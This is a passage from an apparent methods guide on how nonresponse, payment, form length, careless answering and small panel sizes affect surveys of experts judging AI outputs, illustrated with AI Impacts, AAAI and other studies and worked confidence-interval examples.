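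A low response rate can still bias a survey. Response rate and bias are only weakly correlated, so some surveys with low rates are accurate and some with high rates are wrong. When errors do occur, they can be large. The National Research Council reports that even with a 61.4% response rate, a Belgian health survey produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the figure from the census, which 96.5% of people answered.

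A low response rate also makes larger errors possible, though they may not occur. Bethlehem compared the largest possible bias in official Dutch surveys, which about 70% of the sample answered, with that in a website questionnaire that about 170,000 of 12.8 million Dutch adults completed. It was about 13 times greater for the website questionnaire. Most of the reassuring evidence also concerns surveys of the general public with response rates of 25% or more, and expert questionnaires on AI outputs often get far lower response rates.

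### The debate over minimum response rates

Many textbooks and journals nevertheless judge surveys by whether they reach a minimum response rate. *The Response Rate Test*, an article about criminology, quotes a typical textbook rule that a rate below 60% "is a disaster" and reports that editors often reject studies that fall short. The article attributes such rules to custom in the field rather than survey science. AAPOR's *Response Rates Overview* (2022) advises readers to be sceptical of all response rates and to look at other signs of quality, such as how much data is missing and whether the findings agree with other research.

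A minimum response rate limits how much nonresponse can distort the result in the worst case, and it gives researchers a reason to send reminders instead of stopping at the easiest respondents. The National Research Council worries that interviewers who hear that response rates don't matter will infer that their efforts to reach difficult cases don't matter either. But those efforts cost money and do not reliably reduce bias. Pressing reluctant people very hard can even increase bias in some estimates, if the people this brings in are unusual in a relevant way.

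A minimum response rate of 60% would not separate better expert questionnaires from worse ones. It would exclude nearly every large survey of researchers, including the surveys by Grace and colleagues and the Polish one, which had a 21% response rate, but accept a panel of two clinicians who share an office with the researchers, if both answered. The US government's rule seems more useful. When an agency expects fewer than 80% of the sample to respond, it must analyse the likely nonresponse bias, but it need not discard the survey. A study of AI outputs with a 10% response rate should similarly explain who might be missing and why.

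### Why questionnaires about AI are exposed

An email asking specialists to judge AI outputs announces its topic, and the topic divides people. A specialist who uses AI every day may be curious about the outputs and inclined to see their merits. Another may have found an invented reference in a student's thesis and want to put the problem on record. A third may object to AI on principle and refuse to spend an unpaid hour improving it. These motives bias the result because they affect both the decision to reply and the rating. A general survey on health, work and politics is less exposed to this bias because few of people's reasons for replying bear on any single answer.

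These motives can bias the result in different directions, so a reader can't tell which way it is biased by imagining a typical respondent. The result will be too harsh if critics are more eager to respond than enthusiasts, and too favorable if critics boycott the questionnaire. The two effects might also cancel out, making the average right even though the sample lacks moderate opinions.

The lack of payment may add a separate distortion. People who do volunteer work answer surveys at higher rates than those who don't, so surveys with lower response rates usually contain too many volunteers. The difference appears even within demographic groups, so the National Research Council concludes that conventional statistical adjustments cannot remove it. Answering an unpaid questionnaire on AI outputs is also a small act of volunteering, so the experts who respond may be unusually public-spirited.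 A typical study cannot check whether such people also rate more generously.

Open calls are even more vulnerable to distortion, because one side can organise its supporters to respond. Bethlehem describes a 2005 Dutch book prize for which the public chose the winner on a website. Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper campaigned for a new translation of the Bible, which was not among the nominated books. More than 90,000 people voted, and 72% chose it. An open link to a questionnaire about AI art or AI-written fiction could attract a similar campaign from supporters or opponents of AI.

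Self-selection can distort results even without an organized campaign. Before the 2006 Dutch parliamentary election, three polls used panels of people who had signed up online. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.27 to 2 seats per party, even though the pollsters weighted the answers to correct the mix of participants. A face-to-face survey of about 2,600 randomly selected people, roughly as many as in the largest online poll, was off by an average of 0.36 seats per party.

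### The AAAI survey

The AAAI questionnaire on AI-written reviews was voluntary and its topic was contentious, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, which reports the results, gives no response rate. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.67, for identifying technical errors. Human reviews did better on the other three criteria because respondents rated AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions. Of the respondents, 53.9% called the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

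The conference had recruited more than 28,000 committee members and chairs, who returned 1,434 forms about AI reviews. Even if each form came from a different person, only about 5% of them took part. Suppose that replies were as rare among the authors, and that 6.1% of those who found the AI reviews useful replied, against 3.9% of the rest. By Meng's identity, the survey's figure of 53.9% would then be about 11 points too high, and the true share would be about 43%. There is no evidence that reply rates differed in this way, but the survey's strong statistical significance isn't evidence against it, because significance tests deal only with chance.

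Before reading the reviews, 57.8% of respondents had expected AI reviews to be useful and 16.8% had not, as they recalled it afterwards. This might be the usual opinion among people who write papers for an AI conference, or people enthusiastic about AI might have been more likely to fill in the questionnaire.

Authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, which makes it less likely that rejected authors with a grievance produced the preference for AI reviews. Grievance may still have played a part, since an author whose paper was accepted can also resent a careless reviewer.

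The experts who left comments may not have been typical of those who gave ratings. Only 320 comments were usable, and the researchers sorted them into 13 positive and 20 negative themes. They linked the larger number of negative themes to a known tendency of dissatisfied people to comment more. So a questionnaire can overrepresent satisfied people in its ratings and dissatisfied people in its comments.

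The survey's ratings of AI and human reviews are also hard to compare because each form covered a single review, so mostly different people rated the two kinds.

| Review rated | Forms from authors | Forms from committee members and chairs | Authors' share of forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 575 | 1,434 | 29% |
| Human | 2,500 | 1,325 | 65% |

Authors filled in four times as many forms about human reviews as about AI reviews, while committee members and chairs filled in slightly more about AI reviews. This difference can make the pooled results show a preference that nobody holds. Suppose that authors gave both kinds of review an average score of 0, and committee members and chairs gave both an average of 0.6. The pooled average would be 0.43 for AI reviews and 0.21 for human ones, a gap of 0.22 in favour of AI. The researchers avoided this problem by also reporting the two groups separately,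 but self-selection within each group can still distort those comparisons.

### When the same experts judge both

Experts who don't reply are less likely to distort a comparison when each expert rates both items. Suppose half the experts are harsh and rate text A at 2 and text B at 3, while the other half are lenient and rate them at 4 and 5. The average rating of A across all the experts is 3. If lenient experts are twice as likely to reply, the average for A among respondents rises to 3.33. But B still beats A by one point, because every expert rates it one point higher.

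Meng's identity explains why. For a comparison, the opinion *G* is each expert's own difference between the two ratings, so the error depends on the correlation between answering and that difference. Harshness cancels out when it lowers both ratings equally, so whether harsh experts reply no longer matters. The National Research Council similarly reports that associations between two survey variables may be unbiased even when the averages are badly biased, although researchers have studied bias in associations less.

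Having each expert rate both texts does not prevent bias when experts' preferences affect whether they reply. Suppose half the experts are enthusiasts who rate an AI text one point above a human one, and the other half are sceptics who rate it one point below. The true average difference is zero. If enthusiasts are twice as likely to reply, the respondents will favour the AI text by a third of a point on average.

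Hiding which text came from AI removes the most obvious distortion, since experts can't favour a source they don't recognise, but their tastes still differ. In the fiction study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained and general readers disagreed although neither group knew the source of the excerpts. Even with perfect blinding, a survey's result would therefore shift if one group responded more often than the other.

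A panel made up mostly of harsh judges may also show a smaller difference between outputs than the whole profession would, because an expert who gives every output the lowest mark cannot rate one below another. Asking experts which of two texts is better, instead of asking them to rate each one, avoids that problem.

Nonresponse is likely to distort a comparison least when the invited experts feel similarly about both things being compared. If two AI systems wrote the texts and the judges don't know which system wrote which, an expert's attitude to AI should shift both ratings in the same direction, so a low response rate distorts the ranking less. If one text is by a human and the other by an AI, the attitude that leads an expert to open the email may also determine which text they prefer. A 5% response rate is much more worrying for that comparison, even if the same people rated both texts.

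## How missing payment and long forms change who answers and how carefully

Experts with strong feelings about AI have more reason than others to open an email about AI outputs. Payment gives experts a reason to respond that doesn't depend on their opinion of AI, and a short form makes responding easier. Researchers who send a long form without payment depend on the people who care most about the subject, and ask them to concentrate for longer than many of them will.

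### The 2023 payment trial

The most direct evidence on paying AI researchers comes from a trial that Grace and colleagues ran inside their 2023 survey, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The team put its 20,066 addresses in random order, then offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity to the first 1,003 and nothing to the next 1,003. Invitations went out on 11 October and a reminder followed on the 13th. By the 15th, the paid group was answering at a "substantially higher" rate, so the team offered the reward to everyone, including the unpaid group.

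Neither the paper nor the project page gives the two response rates, so a reader can't tell whether payment raised the rate by four percentage points or fifteen. The group sizes set a lower limit, though. About 8% of the survey's emails bounced, leaving some 920 working addresses in each group. At response rates around 15%, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 3 points between groups of that size, so a gap that the researchers thought worth acting on was probably real.

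The comparison may still overstate how much payment raises the final response rate. The team compared the groups after four days, and people who expect $50 may answer sooner as well as more often. With another two weeks and no offer of payment, the unpaid group might have caught up a little. The team then paid that group too, which was fair to its members but ended the comparison.

In the earlier survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues offered a financial reward to the researchers they contacted in 2016, and 352 of 1,634 (21%) replied. They describe no unpaid group, so the response rate doesn't show how many of the 352 would have answered without payment.

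The 2023 trial tested how payment affects the number of people who answer. Whether paid and unpaid respondents hold different opinions matters more to readers of an unpaid study, but the trial was too small to test that well. If 140 people had answered in the paid group and 70 in the unpaid group, a difference in opinion of less than about 14 percentage points could easily have been chance. Running the trial on the full list would have settled the question, but it would have left half the list without an offer that the team already knew was effective.

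### Who payment brings in

Whether payment makes a result more accurate depends on who it persuades to answer. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 specialists, of whom 200 are enthusiastic about AI and 800 are indifferent. If 80% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the others would approve of the outputs, the true approval rate is 48%. Without payment, 20% of the enthusiasts and 3% of the others answer.

| Offer | Enthusiasts who answer | Others who answer | Response rate | Approval among respondents |
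|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 40 | 24 | 6.4% | 65% |
| Payment doubles everyone's chance of answering | 80 | 48 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Payment adds 10 points to everyone's chance | 60 | 104 | 16.4% | 55% |

In the second row, payment doubles the number of answers but doesn't improve accuracy, because enthusiasts still make up the same share of respondents. In the third row, it removes more than half of the error, because an extra ten percentage points more than quadruples the response rate of a group that started at 3% but raises the rate of a group that started at 20% by only half.

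Survey research gives some reason to expect the third pattern. In 2000 Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning proposed the leverage-saliency theory of survey participation, which holds that people weigh the features of a request differently, so that one person answers for the topic, another for the sponsor and a third for the money. In their experiment a cash incentive had less effect on people active in their communities, who were already inclined to help, than on others. An incentive has the most effect on people who lack other motives to answer, and for a questionnaire on AI outputs those are the experts who don't much care about AI.

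Payment also affects who answers. Fifty dollars means more to a doctoral student than to an engineer at a large AI company, and a busy professor may not open the email that offers it. In the 2023 survey, people who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among those who did not respond, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted. The reward cannot be the only reason, since senior people get more requests of every kind, but it is unlikely to have helped. A study that pays may therefore end up with a panel that is too junior instead of one that is too interested in AI. Researchers can check seniority afterwards on people's web pages, but they cannot look up how the experts who did not respond feel about AI.

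The AI Impacts surveys combined the reward with deliberately vague invitations. The 2016 email did not mention the survey's content or goals. The 2023 email described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although it named some of the researchers and linked to earlier surveys. Together, the vague email gives people with strong views less to react to, and the money gives everyone else a reason to continue. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI would outperform people at every task. This is consistent with the survey having reached beyond the most interested people, but without an unpaid comparison group it isn't clear how much the $50 contributed.

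Researchers who ask for ratings of AI outputs have less room to be vague. They could ask for an opinion on "ten short answers to questions in your field" without saying who wrote them, as blinded studies require, but an ethics committee may want participants to know more before they agree to take part.

An unpaid survey can, at no cost, appeal directly to the people it tends to lose. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) prints the invitation to its poll of AI researchers, which asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But the invitation also said that the answers would go into Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which might have led a researcher who thought the subject silly to delete the email.

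### Payment trials in other fields

Medical researchers have run far more trials of this kind than AI researchers have. The Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, collected trials of every method for getting more people to return a questionnaire. In the 2009 edition of its review, offering money multiplied the odds of response to postal questionnaires (the number who answer divided by the number who don't) by 1.87. The odds were 1.61 times higher when the money was sent with the questionnaire than when it was promised on return.

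If 5% of experts would answer without payment, multiplying the odds by 1.87 raises the response rate to about 9%. If 10% would, it raises the rate to about 17%, so more than four in five experts would still not answer in either case. The trials also dealt mainly with postal surveys, many of them of patients and the public, and researchers can't enclose cash in an email.

In a 2007 review of physician surveys, Jonathan VanGeest, Timothy Johnson and Verna Welch found that paying even one dollar raised response rates, while small non-monetary gifts did much less. The sticker trial by Ziegenfuss and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it is more about advertising a payment than making one.

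Peer review is a closer parallel to judging AI outputs, because a specialist has to read an unfamiliar text closely and give a reasoned verdict, normally without pay. In an experiment published in 2014, Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor gave 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* either six weeks to report, four weeks, or four weeks plus $100 for meeting the deadline. The payment sped up reports but had little or no effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. After the payments stopped, referees who had received them were no slower than the unpaid group with the same deadline. Tenured professors responded less than other referees to cash and more to being told that the journal would publish their turnaround times.

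A more recent trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some reviewers $250. About 53% of them accepted the invitation, against about 48% of those offered nothing, and the paid reports were no better or worse. A sum five times the AI Impacts reward therefore raised acceptance by roughly five percentage points. The two requests differ a great deal, since reviewing a paper takes hours and about half the reviewers said yes without payment. A reward has more room to raise the response rate when hardly anyone answers without one.

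Together, the trials suggest that payment raises the number of answers, by a little or a lot, but seldom makes professionals' work better or worse. Payment alone is therefore not a good reason to assume that experts judged AI outputs more carefully.

### Ten dollars for 49 questions

In 2026, Fang and colleagues offered a reward of about $10 for a questionnaire on how reviewers check a paper's citations and how much of the checking they would hand to AI. It had 49 questions, and respondents had to rate each of seven types of citation on four scales, a total of 28 ratings. Even with the reward, only 4.25% of the invited CHI authors and 2.84% of the invited AAAI authors finished.

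The unpaid survey by O'Donovan and colleagues did better than either, with 5.3% finishing, and Grace and colleagues got 14.4% with $50 and a form that took a median of 16 minutes. Too much else differed between these surveys to conclude that offering $10 lowers the response rate or that offering $50 raises it by ten points. Grace and colleagues announced their survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Checking citations is a narrower topic than the future of AI, and by 2026 AI researchers had received many more surveys than in 2023. Only a trial that assigns the offer at random, as in 2023, can separate the effect of payment from these other differences. The 2026 figures do show that paying respondents doesn't guarantee a respectable response rate.

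The payment method also limited who could take part. Fang and colleagues sent rewards through a platform that did not support $10 gift cards in China, and to treat people equally they left out authors from every region where the reward couldn't be redeemed. Chinese researchers write a large share of AAAI's papers. The response rate doesn't reflect this coverage error, because the researchers removed those authors from the list before sending any email.

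Leaving out researchers in China may well have affected the answers. Respondents in Asia wanted AI to do considerably more of the checking than respondents in Europe. If researchers in China share that preference, the survey understates how much help reviewers want from AI. Where their payment service could not send money, Grace and colleagues kept people in the survey by offering a donation to charity instead, though this is a weaker incentive for some.

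### The case for unpaid experts

Unpaid experts have some advantages. People who answer without pay are usually interested in the subject, and an interested specialist may read an output to the end and look up a doubtful reference. Unpaid forms also give people little reason to cheat, unless they want to promote a cause. An open link that pays $50 attracts people who pretend to be specialists, people who fill in the form several times, and software that does both.

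In Schwitzgebel's Dennett test, unpaid blog readers did twice as well as paid online participants. This is not good evidence that the unpaid readers were more motivated, because readers of a philosophy blog know more philosophy than people recruited through a research platform. A bonus would not have given the paid participants that knowledge.

On the other side, unpaid experts may have reasons for answering that bias their ratings. Some may have a stake in the result because they built a rival system or staked their reputation on the view that machines can't do the work. Others may be friends of the researchers. Colleagues who agree to do a research team a favour know what the team hopes to find, and few people enjoy telling a friend that the project's outputs are bad. Nominated panels are especially prone to this problem. Other experts may simply be enthusiastic. Unlike ordinary interest,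 these motives push ratings in a particular direction, and they enter the bias formula through the difference between those who answer and those who don't.

Experts who volunteer out of interest are often biased too. The scientist most willing to spend an evening on AI-written hypotheses may check them most carefully but also be the most inclined to like them. Such volunteers are better for supporting a claim such as "an expert found a fatal error", because finding errors takes care, while paid respondents with less interest in the topic are more useful for estimating what most experts think. A study that uses an unpaid panel should report how the researchers knew its members and whether the members had a stake in the result.

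### Leaving before the end

*Break-off* means starting a questionnaire and leaving before the end. It loses people whom the invitation had already persuaded, and the loss varies widely.

| Survey | Began | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2,650 | 95% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 536 | 73% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 7,595 | 5,318 | 70% |
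| Survey on open peer review, 2025 | 4,102 | 2,385 | 58% |

The last row comes from *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of people involved in the ICLR conference about whether reviews should be public. The programme chairs sent everyone the same anonymous link, and the description of recruitment mentions no payment.

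The gap between 95% and 58% comes partly from how completion was counted. Grace and colleagues' completion rate would have been 81% if they had counted everyone who opened the form. Rao and colleagues counted every response their survey software recorded, which may include people who only looked at the first page, so 81% against 58% is probably the fairer comparison. AI Impacts thinks the software counted anyone who saw the last question as having finished, even if they had skipped most of the form.

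Payment may explain some of the rise in completion from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023, because it gives people a reason to finish the survey. It can't explain the whole rise, because the 2023 team also changed the order and flow of the questions and recruited from more venues.

When people leave a survey matters more than how many leave. Of the 1,717 people who left the 23-question peer-review survey, only 153 got past the first five questions. People who leave after three or four questions are more like those who would have refused the invitation had they known the topic than those worn down by the form's length. Leaving late is a better sign that a form is too long.

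Rao and colleagues checked whether the loss of respondents mattered by adding the unfinished responses back in, and no result moved by more than 3%. But for the later questions, this could add at most 153 people to the 2,385 who finished, or 6% of the combined group, so those 153 would have had to differ from the finishers by 50 points to shift a result by 3. The check does suggest that the people who left late were not extremely different from the finishers. The other 1,564 never reached the later questions, and their early answers don't show what they would have said.

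Even a few departures can change the results of an expert panel. Suppose that 20 specialists start to rate a set of AI answers and 5 leave halfway, annoyed by how bad the answers are. The 15 who finish will like the answers better than the 20 did. If the researchers report only complete questionnaires, they discard the ratings that the 5 gave before leaving, which are evidence of this difference.

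### Skipping and satisficing

People who stay can still give less than the form asks for, most honestly by skipping questions. In the 2023 survey, respondents could skip every question but one, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90.3%, for a question about how many years it would take before AI could do an AI researcher's job. Everyone answered the required question, but when people can't skip a question, some answers may come from those who have nothing to say.

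Careless answers are hard to detect. Giving them is usually called *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is merely good enough. The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in 1991. Answering well requires understanding the question, searching memory for relevant information, combining it into a judgment, and matching that judgment to the options on the form. A tired respondent does each step less thoroughly, or skips the middle two and picks something that looks reasonable. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is hard, when the respondent is less able to do it, and when motivation is low.

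Judging AI outputs is hard, and experts get tired like anyone else. A clinician who has stopped checking doses can still see that an answer is fluent, well organised and polite. Current AI systems are very good at producing such text, so satisficing is likely to raise the ratings as well as make them less precise. It can also lead a respondent to give an output the same mark for accuracy, usefulness and style. An expert in a hurry can now also paste an output into an AI model and copy the marks it suggests. The models in the study by Bao and colleagues rarely gave low ratings, so copied marks would hide the worst outputs.

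In an experiment published in 2009, Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak told people, at random, that a web questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The longer the announced time, the fewer people started and the fewer finished. The researchers also put the blocks of questions in random order, so they could compare answers to the same question at different places in the form. When a question came late, people answered it faster, wrote less in the open boxes and gave more uniform answers on the rating scales. The respondents weren't specialists, who may tolerate longer forms, but nothing suggests that length doesn't affect specialists too.

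If every expert sees the AI outputs in the same order, they will be most tired when they judge the last ones, so a system whose answers always come last will be judged differently from one whose answers always come first. Randomizing the order spreads the tiredness evenly across systems, so it still adds noise to each system's score but doesn't favour any of them.

Some answers to the surveys by Grace and colleagues were logically impossible, which gives a rough measure of careless or confused answering. An event can't be less likely to happen within 50 years than within 20, yet 206 of 2,752 respondents (7.5%) gave descending probabilities at least once in 2023, compared with 38 of 711 (5.3%) in 2022. The 2023 survey also kept more people to the end. The share of impossible answers may have risen because people who would have quit in 2022 stayed in 2023 and answered badly, although the 2023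 form also asked about new topics. Some of those who gave impossible answers probably mistook the three probabilities for shares that must add up to 100.

### Asking each expert less

The obvious remedy is a shorter form, but reading time limits how short it can be. An expert who reads 250 words a minute needs 12 minutes to read ten 300-word outputs, before judging any of them. The Dennett quiz included fifty paragraphs for experts to read.

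A *split questionnaire* keeps all the questions but gives each person a random subset of them. The AI Impacts surveys have done this since 2016. In 2023, respondents each gave forecasts for four of the 39 tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task. The median completion time was 16 minutes.

Giving each respondent only some of the questions means fewer answers to each one. About 250 random answers give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on a yes/no question, where the full 2,778 would give about 2. In the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents, some tasks had as few as 24 answers. The loss is worse for any analysis that needs two answers from the same person. If each respondent gets four of 39 tasks at random, only about 22 of 2,778 will see any given pair, too few to show whether people who are optimistic about one task are optimistic about the other.

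Giving each respondent only part of the questionnaire works in large surveys but often not in small panels. If 25 experts each judge 10 of 40 outputs, every output gets about six judgments, but on average only one or two experts see any given pair. That is too few for a comparison of two AI systems, which depends on the same person judging both. The solution is to assign whole questions, so that an expert who gets question 7 sees both systems' answers to it. How many experts and outputs a study needs is a separate calculation, and it can't make up for splitting the pairs.

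*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) used different designs for experts and for the public. Each of its 24 short scenarios described a fictional chatbot going wrong and was meant to illustrate one type of failure. The researchers randomly assigned 960 members of the public to one scenario each, about 40 people per scenario. The experts' job was to check the failure-type labels, so it made sense to show the scenarios to the same few people. Eight specialists in responsible AI were paid $50 each for this task, which the researchers expected to take an hour. The median time was 45 minutes.

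After the specialists' check, Li and colleagues moved two scenarios to a different type of failure and recorded additional plausible types for four others, so the check changed a quarter of the set. Eight people can't represent all specialists in responsible AI, but the researchers needed them only to find doubtful labels, which they did. If each expert went through all 24 scenarios, 45 minutes allowed less than two minutes for each one. That is enough time for a few sentences about a chatbot, but far too little for a page of medical advice.

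### Stating the time and letting people stop

Li and colleagues overestimated the time when they planned for an hour, but overestimating is better than underestimating. If researchers promise ten minutes and send a form that takes thirty, more people will start, but many will quit soon after the ten minutes are up, and those who continue may rush. An accurate estimate deters some experts at once, as Galesic and Bosnjak found, but those who accept it have set the time aside. The estimate should come from a trial with people like the intended respondents, because the researchers already know the outputs and will read them faster than respondents will.

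Letting people save their answers and come back later suits specialists, whose free time comes in short stretches. It works reliably only if each person has a private link, because an anonymous link usually depends on the browser to save progress. With an anonymous link, a person who starts on a phone and finishes on an office computer appears as one unfinished response and one complete response. Some of the 1,717 unfinished responses to the anonymous peer-review survey may have come from people who are also among the 2,385 who finished.

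Private links let the researchers, or at least their software, identify who gave which answer, so an expert may be less frank about a colleague's system. Interruptions make the recorded time unreliable, since a form left open over a weekend appears to have taken two days. An expert's standards may also drift between sessions, so that outputs judged on Monday get harsher marks than those judged on Friday.

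### Excluding fast and careless answers

Many researchers try to correct for careless answers by removing people who answered too fast to have read the material. Some set the minimum time in minutes, and others set it as a fraction of the median. A minimum time catches people who clicked through without reading, and a reading speed of several thousand words a minute is good evidence that someone did. But it can also remove honest respondents, who among experts may be the best ones.

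A fast rating can still be a sound one. A cardiologist who sees a lethal dose in the second line of an answer doesn't need to read the rest before giving it the lowest mark. Someone with years of practice in the exact topic will also be quicker than someone from a neighbouring specialty. Suppose that 30 experts judge an AI system's answers and 12 of them, or 40%, approve. Six of the 18 who disapprove were very fast because they spotted the same serious error. If the study excludes responses faster than a minimum time in order to improve its data, and this removes those six, it will report that 12 of 24 experts, or 50%, approve.

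If a questionnaire is split so that some people get shorter sets of outputs than others, a single minimum completion time is unfair. The minimum should depend on the number of words each person had to read. Recording the time spent on each output is more useful than recording only the total, because the total will look normal for a respondent who worked carefully through eight outputs and clicked past the last two. With times for each output, the researchers can drop those two judgments and keep the other eight.

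Attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer or an instruction to tick a particular box, don't penalise people for answering quickly. Fang and colleagues put one in each half of their form and excluded 8 of the 128 CHI authors who finished it and 13 of the 98 AAAI authors. About one in eight of the AAAI authors therefore failed a test that only required reading the question. Some of the 13 may have paid attention everywhere else, and some specialists find such questions insulting. But without the checks, the researchers could not have noticed the difference between the two groups.

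Grace and colleagues mostly removed impossible forecasts and kept the same respondents' other answers. This lost less information than removing the respondents entirely, but a person who gave one impossible answer may have been careless with the others. Researchers should choose their exclusion rule before they see the results and report the main finding both with and without the excluded responses. Readers can then see if, for example, excluding six fast respondents changes whether a majority of experts approves.

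## How much a small panel can show

Even if researchers drew their experts at random from a complete list and every expert answered carefully, the result would still be uncertain, because another draw would have picked different people. This sampling error is the easiest error to calculate, but the calculation gives only a minimum, since few real panels are random draws. The calculation also assumes one answer per expert, and repeated judgments by one person carry less information than the same number from different people.

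### Two intervals for a share

Suppose that *X* of *n* experts say yes, a share of *p* = *X*/*n*. Introductory textbooks compute the 95% confidence interval with the Wald formula:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This formula works badly for small panels. If all 13 members of a panel say yes, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty. McGrath and Burke (2021) calculate in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* that, for a trait that 1% of a population has, the interval from a sample of 24 people contains the true share only 21% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. In the other 79% of samples, nobody has the trait, and the formula gives an interval from zero to zero.

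The Wilson interval avoids this. It consists of every possible true share that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where the standard error comes from the possible share and not from the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, the formula is:

(*X* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4)

The centre of the interval is roughly the share of yes answers after adding two yeses and two noes to the panel's responses, so it is closer to 50% than the observed share.

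The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes directly from the probabilities of each possible count. Its lower end is the true share *L* at which a random panel would give *X* or more yes answers only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the true share *U* at which a panel would give *X* or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

- the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *L*^*k* (1 − *L*)^(*n* − *k*) for *k* from *X* to *n* equals 0.025
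- the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *U*^*k* (1 − *U*)^(*n* − *k*) for *k* from 0 to *X* equals 0.025

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The exact interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time whatever that share is, and some regulators require it for this reason. It is wider than the Wilson interval by about 1/*n*, or 4 percentage points for 25 experts (Thulin, 2013, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*). Either interval is acceptable for an expert panel, provided the researchers choose before they see the result.

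### The robot question

On the Dennett test's question about robots with beliefs, the 25 experts chose among the five answers as follows.

| Answer | Experts | Share | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: some existing robots already have beliefs | 11 | 44% | 27–63% | 24–65% |
| Model: chess computers compared with people | 8 | 32% | 17–52% | 15–54% |
| Dennett | 5 | 20% | 9–39% | 7–41% |
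| Model: difficult but possible | 1 | 4% | 1–20% | 0–20% |
| Model: people should build one | 0 | 0% | 0–13% | 0–14% |

Eleven of the 25 experts chose the leading model answer and five chose Dennett's. The intervals for the two shares overlap, but two shares can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. A *sign test* compares the two answers directly, using only the 16 experts who chose one of them. If both answers were equally popular, a split of 11 to 5 or a more lopsided one, in either direction, would occur in about one panel in five (*p* = 0.21), so this panel does not establish that the model's answer is more popular than Dennett's among all Dennett experts.

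Even that figure overstates the evidence for the model, because the comparison uses the most popular of four model answers, which nobody had picked in advance. One of four equally good answers will usually attract more votes than the others by luck. The only other question where a model answer came first was the one about free will, where the split was 11 to 8 and the sign test gives *p* = 0.65.

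Some findings from the same 25 people are much firmer. Twenty of them chose one of the model's answers to the robot question, and the interval for that share is 61–91%, so most experts would probably have missed Dennett's answer. Blind guessing would also miss it 80% of the time, but a chi-squared test shows that guessing would spread people this unevenly across the five answers only about two times in a thousand. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report an interval of 4.19 to 5.97 for the average number of correct answers out of ten. The whole interval is far below the eight they had predicted, so 25 people were enough to refute the prediction.

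### Intervals for panels of different sizes

The table shows the Wilson interval when about 60% of the panel say yes, and the lower end of the exact interval when everyone does.

| Experts | Say yes | Wilson interval | Width | Lower limit if all say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 23–88% | 65 points | 48% |
| 13 | 8 | 36–82% | 47 points | 75% |
| 25 | 15 | 41–77% | 36 points | 86% |
| 50 | 30 | 46–72% | 26 points | 93% |
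| 100 | 60 | 50–69% | 19 points | 96% |
| 200 | 120 | 53–67% | 13 points | 98% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many experts. If 60% of 25 respondents agree, the share among all experts could still be below half. With the same 60% among about 100 respondents, the lower end of the interval is just above 50%. Unanimity is far more informative. If all 25 respondents agree, it is unlikely that fewer than 86% of all experts would.

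### Thirteen climate scientists

In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), climate scientists worked with an assistant built on Google's Gemini models to write a report of about 8,000 words on the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents. In a questionnaire afterwards, 54% of respondents said the assistant had sped up the work two to three times, 8% said four to six times, 8% said seven to ten times and 31% said more than ten times.

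These percentages correspond to 7, 1, 1 and 4 of the 13 scientists. An appendix gives the same counts and confirms that all 13 answered every multiple-choice question. So every respondent reported at least a twofold speed-up, although the form also offered "no speedup" and "slower". The exact 95% confidence interval for the share reporting such a speed-up has a lower limit of 75%, the number whose thirteenth power is 0.025. If the 13 were a random draw, as many as a quarter of all such scientists might have reported a smaller gain or none.

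The other results are less certain. The share reporting a speed-up of more than ten times could be from 13% to 58%. Four scientists agreed that the assistant's first draft had anchored their thinking, which would have narrowed the evidence they considered. Three disagreed and six were neutral. The paper reports "no majority concern", which is true of these 13 people, but the interval for 4 of 13 is also 13–58%, so a majority of comparable scientists might share the concern.

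Bias and misjudgment are probably larger sources of error in this survey than chance, and a confidence interval doesn't account for them. The scientists are among the paper's authors, so they were rating an experiment they helped carry out. They also had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The software logged 46 and a half hours, and most of those who gave an estimate put comparable work without AI at 100 to 200 hours, which implies a speed-up of two to four times. Yet five of the 13 reported a speed-up of seven times or more. Some may have been thinking only of their own part, like the participant who logged two hours and estimated that the same contribution would normally take 16.

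### When nobody says so

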